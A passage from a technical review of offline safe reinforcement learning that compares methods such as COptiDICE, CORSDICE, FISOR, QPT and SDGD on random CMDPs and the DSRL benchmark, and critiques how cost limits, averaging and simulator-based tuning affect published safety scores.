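Lee and colleagues tested COptiDICE's bound on 10,000 random CMDPs with 50 states, four actions and a cost limit of 0.1. The only reward was in a state hard to reach from the start. One action always had zero cost, so a safe policy always existed. The policy that generated the data had a cost of 0.09 in one version of the experiment and 0.11 in the other. Each dataset contained between 10 and 2,000 trajectories of at most 50 steps.

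The COptiDICE paper compares its method, with and without the upper bound, to three simpler approaches. The first is plain behaviour cloning. The second fits a transition model to the data and solves the linear programme for that model. The third, C-SPIBB, adds a Lagrange multiplier to a method that copies the data policy wherever there are few records.

When the data policy was safe and the dataset was small, solving the fitted model led to severe cost violations without improving on the data policy's reward. The solution exploited the model's errors on rarely recorded transitions. C-SPIBB and COptiDICE without the bound did better on both reward and cost because they stay close to the data. COptiDICE with the bound kept to the cost limit more strictly.

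When the data policy was unsafe, every method violated the limit except COptiDICE with the bound, which generally met it. The data policy exceeded the limit by only 10%, but staying close to it no longer protected against violations. The penalty on distance from the data adds no margin for error in the estimated cost.

The pattern was similar for limits from 0.08 to 0.12 and for datasets that mixed the two data policies in an 80:20 ratio. COptiDICE also kept its advantage when the data policy used only two or three of the four actions. But these results are averages over the 10,000 problems, so an average cost below 0.1 does not show that every policy was safe.

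The second set of experiments used four simulated control tasks: Cartpole, Walker, Quadruped and Humanoid. Each step that broke a safety rule had a cost of 1, and the limit on average cost was 0.1 for the first two tasks and 0.3 for the others. Saved versions of an agent trained online generated the trajectories, 80% of which were safe. Behaviour cloning was generally safe but earned little reward. COptiDICE often exceeded the limit without the bound. Adding the bound made it stay within the limit more reliably, and it still earned considerably more reward than cloning.

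Lee and colleagues also included C-CRR, an actor-critic method with a Lagrange multiplier. On three of the tasks it had a lower cost than cloning but also clearly less reward. It is a weak baseline because, like BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, it averages estimated future cost over the recorded states instead of the start states.

When the share of safe trajectories in the Walker data was reduced from 80% to 50% and 20%, reward and cost rose for every method because the unsafe trajectories were also more rewarding. At 20%, COptiDICE without the bound severely violated the cost limit, while the full version was much more robust.

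### Setting ε

Lee and colleagues set $\epsilon=0.1/N$ in the random CMDPs, where $N$ is the number of trajectories. In CoinDICE's terms, the resulting confidence level depends on how many independent observations a trajectory contains. The one-sided confidence is only about 67% if each trajectory counts as one observation, but about 99.9% if each of its 50 steps counts separately. The steps of a trajectory are usually correlated, so the appropriate figure is probably somewhere in between. Neither figure is a guarantee for COptiDICE, because $w$ is fixed and the same data determine the policy.

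Still, the $1/n$ scaling is a sensible starting point, with $n$ as a cautious count of independent observations, because a fixed $\epsilon$ would keep roughly the same margin however much data the learner had. Lee and colleagues found that larger values of $\epsilon$ made the policies more conservative, and that the bound reduced reward most when the dataset was very small.

The lost reward is roughly $\lambda$ times the margin, since $\lambda$ is the rate at which reward falls as the limit tightens. In the three-action problem with the data frequencies above and almost no penalty for leaving the data, $\epsilon=0.01$ reduces A's share from 50% to about 43%. Reward falls from 0.90 to 0.885, close to the loss of 0.014 predicted from $\lambda=0.2$ and a margin of 0.07.

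The same $\epsilon$ is much more demanding when the limit is tight. If each record has a weighted cost of 0 or 1 and the flow constraint is left out, a limit of 0.145 permits an estimated cost of 0.10 at $\epsilon=0.01$. A limit of 0.02 permits only about 0.006, less than a third of that limit. The margin also uses up slack, which can make $\lambda$ very large. If even the lowest-cost policy has a bound above $b$, no policy qualifies and $\lambda$ rises indefinitely. The designer then needs more data, a looser limit or lower confidence.

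No value of $\epsilon$ protects against a hazard that is absent from the data. Reweighting can only increase the share of costly records in the data, so if no record has a cost, the bound is at most zero for every $\epsilon$. But if 200 independent records contain no cost, the true frequency of a costly event could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence, which is more than a limit of 0.01 allows.

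## Comparing the methods on common benchmarks

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* introduced DSRL (Datasets for Safe RL), a benchmark with 38 simulated tasks and about 75,000 recorded trajectories. Most recent methods have been tested on it.

| Suite | Tasks | Behaviour | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 21 | A point or car navigates among hazards; robots run or swim under a speed limit | 51,709 |
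| Bullet Safety Gym | 8 | A ball, car, drone or ant-like robot runs or circles | 14,498 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | A car drives in traffic | 9,000 |

To make the data, the benchmark's creators trained agents online with several safe learning algorithms, each under a range of cost limits. They pooled the trajectories and thinned them out wherever many had similar reward and cost. The data therefore usually contain good behaviour at many levels of cost, which helps any method that imitates the right trajectories. Filters can make the data harder to learn from. One removes the trajectories with high reward and low cost, and another relabels some high-cost trajectories as having low cost and high reward. With the relabelled data, CPQ performed much worse on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, earning less reward and incurring more cost.

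### Normalised scores and cost limits

DSRL scores a policy's average episode return $G$ and average episode cost $K$, both undiscounted, as

$$\text{reward}=\frac{G-G_{\min}}{G_{\max}-G_{\min}},\qquad \text{cost}=\frac{K}{L},$$

where $G_{\min}$ and $G_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task and $L$ is the episode cost limit. As in the earlier tables, a cost of at most 1 counts as safe. The trajectory with the highest return may be unsafe, so the best reward within the limit can be well below 1. A negative reward means that the policy earned less than the worst recorded trajectory.

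The original protocol averages results over three cost limits per task, which are 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two suites. This average can hide a violation. For example, a policy whose cost in Safety-Gymnasium is 34 whatever the limit exceeds the limit of 20, but its normalised costs of 1.7, 0.85 and 0.43 average to 0.99.

Later papers often set tighter cost limits. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) use 10 for every task. Keswani and colleagues use 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere.

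### Results under the original limits

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of visitation-space methods with Lagrangian ones. They gave every method the same tuning budget and trained for a million steps, ten times as long as in the original benchmark. Each table cell gives the reward, then the cost. BC-Safe is behaviour cloning trained only on trajectories within the cost limit.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet | MetaDrive |
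|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 0.35 / 0.68 | 0.49 / 0.84 | 0.45 / 0.18 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.56 / 3.15 | 0.75 / 1.78 | 1.33 / 2.43 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.47 / 2.94 | 0.02 / 1.56 | 0.01 / 0.14 |
| COptiDICE | 0.48 / 1.78 | 0.59 / 1.47 | 0.73 / 1.58 |
| CORSDICE | 0.40 / 0.71 | 0.54 / 0.77 | 0.62 / 0.85 |

COptiDICE exceeded the limit on average in every suite, and its cost was below 1 on only 12 of the 38 tasks. CORSDICE, which corrects the cost estimate of a semi-gradient method, kept its cost below 1 on all 38. Its cost also fell as the limit was tightened, while the cost of some other methods rose. BEAR-Lag was safe only in MetaDrive, where it obtained almost no reward.

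Solving the problem in visitation space is not enough to make a policy safe, since COptiDICE also does this and its policies can still be unsafe. CORSDICE's reward is only 0.05 higher than BC-Safe's in the first two suites and 0.17 higher in MetaDrive. Its safety advantage is visible in the results for individual tasks, where BC-Safe exceeded the cost limit on eight.

PDOCRL has scores only on the eight Bullet tasks. It was safe on all of them, but its average reward was only 0.30, with 0.10 or less on half the tasks. Ko and colleagues list BC-Safe at a reward of 0.52 and a cost of 0.82, using scores from the benchmark paper. CORSDICE was also safe on all eight tasks and earned 0.54, although it trained for ten times as many steps. PDOCRL has a stronger theoretical guarantee than CORSDICE, but so far much of its safety has come from policies that do very little.

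### Tighter limits and more flexible policies

Kim and colleagues also built D-CORSDICE, which replaces CORSDICE's Gaussian policy with a diffusion model. The model first learns to imitate the actions in the data. CORSDICE's action weights then steer it towards better actions. The agent samples several actions from the model and takes the one with the highest estimated value.

They compared it with FISOR, which aims for no violations, and with two methods that generate behaviour to match a target. CDT, the Constrained Decision Transformer, predicts the next action from recent states and actions, the reward still to be earned and the cost still allowed. TREBI generates a stretch of future trajectory with a diffusion model, guided by the gradient of a learned cost predictor. The comparison covers 26 tasks, with a cost limit of 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere.

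| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (9 tasks) | Bullet (8) | MetaDrive (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.50 / 4.31 | 0.63 / 2.09 | 0.25 / 1.45 |
| TREBI | 0.28 / 1.36 | 0.56 / 2.45 | 0.13 / 3.18 |
| FISOR | 0.30 / 0.35 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.25 |
| D-CORSDICE | 0.29 / 0.62 | 0.47 / 0.36 | 0.43 / 0.23 |

Only FISOR and D-CORSDICE were safe on all 26 tasks. D-CORSDICE earned a higher reward on 16, FISOR on eight, and they tied on two. This scoring favours D-CORSDICE, because FISOR tries to avoid every violation and gets no credit for keeping its cost further below the limit.

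The choice of tasks favours FISOR. The 26 tasks leave out the four Circle tasks in Safety-Gymnasium. Hu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both tested FISOR on those four with a cost limit of 10, and it exceeded the limit on all of them. Its cost on PointCircle1 was about 13 times the limit in one paper and 16 times in the other.

Policy-space methods can also meet tight cost limits, as O3SRL did on its eight robot tasks. The poor results of BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag are therefore stronger evidence against these two early combinations of offline RL and Lagrange multipliers than against Lagrange multipliers in general.

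### SDGD and QPT

Two methods from 2026 fit neither formulation neatly. SDGD, from Chen and colleagues, plans by sampling trajectories $\tau$ from

$$p(\tau\mid L)\;\propto\;p_D(\tau)\,\mathbf 1\{C(\tau)\le L\}\,e^{\eta R(\tau)},$$

where $p_D$ is the distribution of recorded trajectories, $C(\tau)$ and $R(\tau)$ are a trajectory's total cost and reward, and $\eta$ sets the weight on reward. A diffusion model takes the limit $L$ as an input, so one trained model can serve many limits. A separate reward predictor steers the samples towards higher reward. Since reward and cost often rise together, Chen and colleagues subtract a large penalty from the predictor's training label whenever a trajectory incurs cost in its first few steps, which are the ones the agent will execute before it plans again.

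TREBI, by contrast, steers with a cost predictor. Chen and colleagues found that such predictions correlated weakly with true cost. When they swapped the roles in SDGD, using a predictor for cost and an input for reward, the planner exceeded the cost limit on all five tasks they tested.

QPT, from Hu and colleagues, builds on the same kind of transformer as CDT. Its training loss is the error in imitating recorded actions, minus a multiple of the estimated reward, plus a multiple of the estimated cost. This is close to a Lagrangian policy objective with a fixed multiplier on cost. When the agent runs, QPT generates actions for several targets, rejects those whose estimated future cost exceeds the remaining budget, and takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward. The check is lenient whenever $\gamma$ is below 1, because it compares a discounted cost estimate with an undiscounted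 budget.

Both methods learn partly by imitating trajectories that turned out well, which does not help if the good outcomes were due to chance. The theorem for QPT therefore assumes transitions are almost deterministic. If an outcome deviates from the expected one with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, the error term over $H$ steps is at least $4\epsilon H^2$. Over 1,000 steps, keeping that term below a cost of 10 requires $\epsilon$ to be under 2.5 in a million.

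With a cost limit of 10, QPT was safe on all 38 tasks and SDGD on 36. Their average costs were almost equal, at 0.71 and 0.70, but QPT's average reward was 0.53 and SDGD's was 0.33. The SDGD paper does not include a comparison with BC-Safe, which was safe on 37 tasks in Hu and colleagues' tests, with an average reward of 0.41.

Three of the papers test on the same nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 10, so their results can be roughly compared. The averages below come from the papers' scores on each task.

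| Method | Scores from | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| QPT | Hu and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| BC-Safe | Hu and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| COptiDICE | Chen and colleagues | 0.31 | 5.94 |
| SDGD | Chen and colleagues | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| FISOR | Kim and colleagues | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| D-CORSDICE | Kim and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| BC-Safe with a diffusion model | Kim and colleagues | 0.27 | 1.69 |

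D-CORSDICE, the best visitation-space method, is level with SDGD and FISOR on these tasks and behind QPT. Such rankings call for caution, because the two versions of BC-Safe differ more from each other than SDGD, FISOR and D-CORSDICE do. Their rewards differ by 0.10, and only one is safe on average.

### One method, several scores

The scores for COptiDICE on the nine MetaDrive tasks show how much a baseline can vary between papers.

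| Scores from | Limit | Reward | Normalised cost | Episode cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 10, 20 and 40 | 0.73 | 1.58 | – |
| Hu and colleagues | 10 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 9 |
| Chen and colleagues | 10 | 0.61 | 5.02 | 50 |
| Keswani and colleagues | 5 | 0.63 | 10.26 | 51 |

The second and third rows cover the same tasks with the same cost limit, but COptiDICE's policy is safe and hardly moves in one, while in the other it drives well and incurs five times the cost limit. Across all 38 tasks, Hu and colleagues report that COptiDICE stays within the limit on 14, while Chen and colleagues report two. For CDT, the counts are 23 and 16. Differences in tuning could explain much of this, since Hu and colleagues select the safe configuration with the highest reward whenever one exists.

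Some scores also seem to come from a different protocol. Hu and colleagues state that they ran the baselines themselves. Yet on the four Button tasks, all 24 of their scores for BCQ-Lag, CPQ and COptiDICE are identical to those in the original benchmark table, which averages over limits of 20, 40 and 80. A new run with a limit of 10 would be very unlikely to reproduce them. Measuring costs against the looser limits probably makes these three methods look safer than they would with a limit of 10.

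Comparisons within a paper are more reliable than comparisons between papers, but only if the researchers put similar effort into every method. Kim and colleagues did so for their first table. For their second, they took the scores for CDT, TREBI and FISOR from the FISOR paper. Ko and colleagues took all their baseline scores from the benchmark paper.

### Unsafe tasks, idle policies and single runs

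An average cost over tasks can look safe when some tasks are not. SDGD's average of 0.70 includes costs of 2.74 on PointCircle1 and 4.56 on DroneCircle. A single task can also make an average look unsafe. In the original benchmark table, BC-Safe's average cost in MetaDrive is 1.20 because one of the three tasks shown has a cost of 3.25.

Counting safe tasks avoids this problem but gives full credit to policies that do nothing. Chen and colleagues count CPQ as safe on 14 tasks, but nine of those are driving tasks where its reward is about −0.05. QPT is counted as safe on every task, including CarButton1 and CarButton2, where its rewards are −0.15 and −0.33. Counting the tasks where a policy is safe and earns more reward than BC-Safe would be more useful.

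Scores for single tasks are still averages, usually over 20 episodes for each of three to five training runs. On CarGoal2, FOCAL's cost was 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10 across three runs. As with O3SRL on DroneRun, one run must have had a cost of about twice the limit and the other two almost none, so a user who trains only one policy could get a cost far from the average.

DSRL's criterion also averages cost over the episodes within a run. Keswani and colleagues point out that this applies even to methods like theirs that aim to avoid violations in every state. A policy can therefore be scored as safe despite a few episodes with very high cost. None of the main tables gives the share of episodes over the cost limit, which would be easy to add.

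### Settings chosen with the simulator

Published scores often depend on testing policies before deployment, which the intended users of offline learning cannot do. Kim and colleagues searched over penalty weights from 0.001 to 100, measured the resulting policies in the simulator, and reported the one with the highest return among those within the cost limit. If no policy met the limit, they reported the one with the smallest violation. Hu and colleagues used the same rule.

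Choosing in this way favours policies whose measured cost is below their true cost by chance, as does optimising against an estimated cost. If five configurations each have a true cost of 1.05, and episode costs have a standard deviation equal to their mean, there is an 89% chance that at least one will appear safe over 60 episodes. Many of the published costs are just below the limit: 13 of QPT's 38 and 10 of CORSDICE's are between 0.90 and 0.99. Many of those policies may be safe, but confirming it would require fresh episodes.

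There is little evidence on how well these methods perform when their settings are chosen from the data alone. The closest comes from Kim and colleagues, who tested return estimates and found that the corrected density ratio reduced the error at all three penalty weights they tried. A user could rank configurations by such estimates, but the test covered return on tasks without cost limits, and Kim and colleagues did not use the estimates to choose a policy.

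If a method is safe under most settings, users can choose those settings less carefully. In MetaDrive, SDGD met the cost limit with 15 of 16 combinations of its two guidance strengths, with rewards from 0.31 to 0.49. This result is encouraging for users without a simulator, though it covers only one suite. QPT seems more sensitive to its settings. On HopperVelocity, raising the weight on estimated reward helped up to a value of 1, but at 2 the reward fell sharply.

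### Comparisons that isolate one change

None of these comparisons includes a score for COPO, the projection method. The benchmark paper cites COPO but does not use it as a baseline. COPO's only published tests are on the small grid and the walking robot, so its rank among current methods is unknown.

For the other methods, a difference in score seldom has a single cause. BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE use different formulations, but they also differ in how they stay near the data, what their networks learn and how they produce a policy. Several experiments change less at a time:

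| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| D-CORSDICE and diffusion BC-Safe | Type of policy network | Learned action weights, or a filter on trajectories |
| PDOCRL and its variant | Tasks and data | Policy as an unknown, or extracted afterwards |
| FOCAL with two policy objectives | Value functions, action selection | Direct improvement, or weighted cloning |
| QPT with parts removed | Transformer | Value functions and added data |

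The first of these comparisons gives the best evidence for CORSDICE's weights. D-CORSDICE was safe on all 26 tasks, while diffusion cloning of safe trajectories was safe on 16. D-CORSDICE also earned a higher average reward in every suite. In the FOCAL experiment, replacing only the policy objective with weighted cloning made the method exceed the cost limit several times during training on AntVelocity and DroneCircle, while the original stayed below it. On HopperVelocity, QPT's transformer alone had a reward of 0.04 and a cost of 1.49, while the full method had a reward of 0.88 and a cost of 0.45.

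These experiments show that policy extraction and value estimates matter a great deal, but none compares the two formulations. CORSDICE also leaves that comparison open because it combines them. Its policy training approximately solves a policy-space problem, and only its cost estimate uses the visitation distribution. A direct test would keep that policy training and replace the cost estimate with fitted Q evaluation. If safety then deteriorated, CORSDICE's better safety would be attributable to its use of the visitation distribution.
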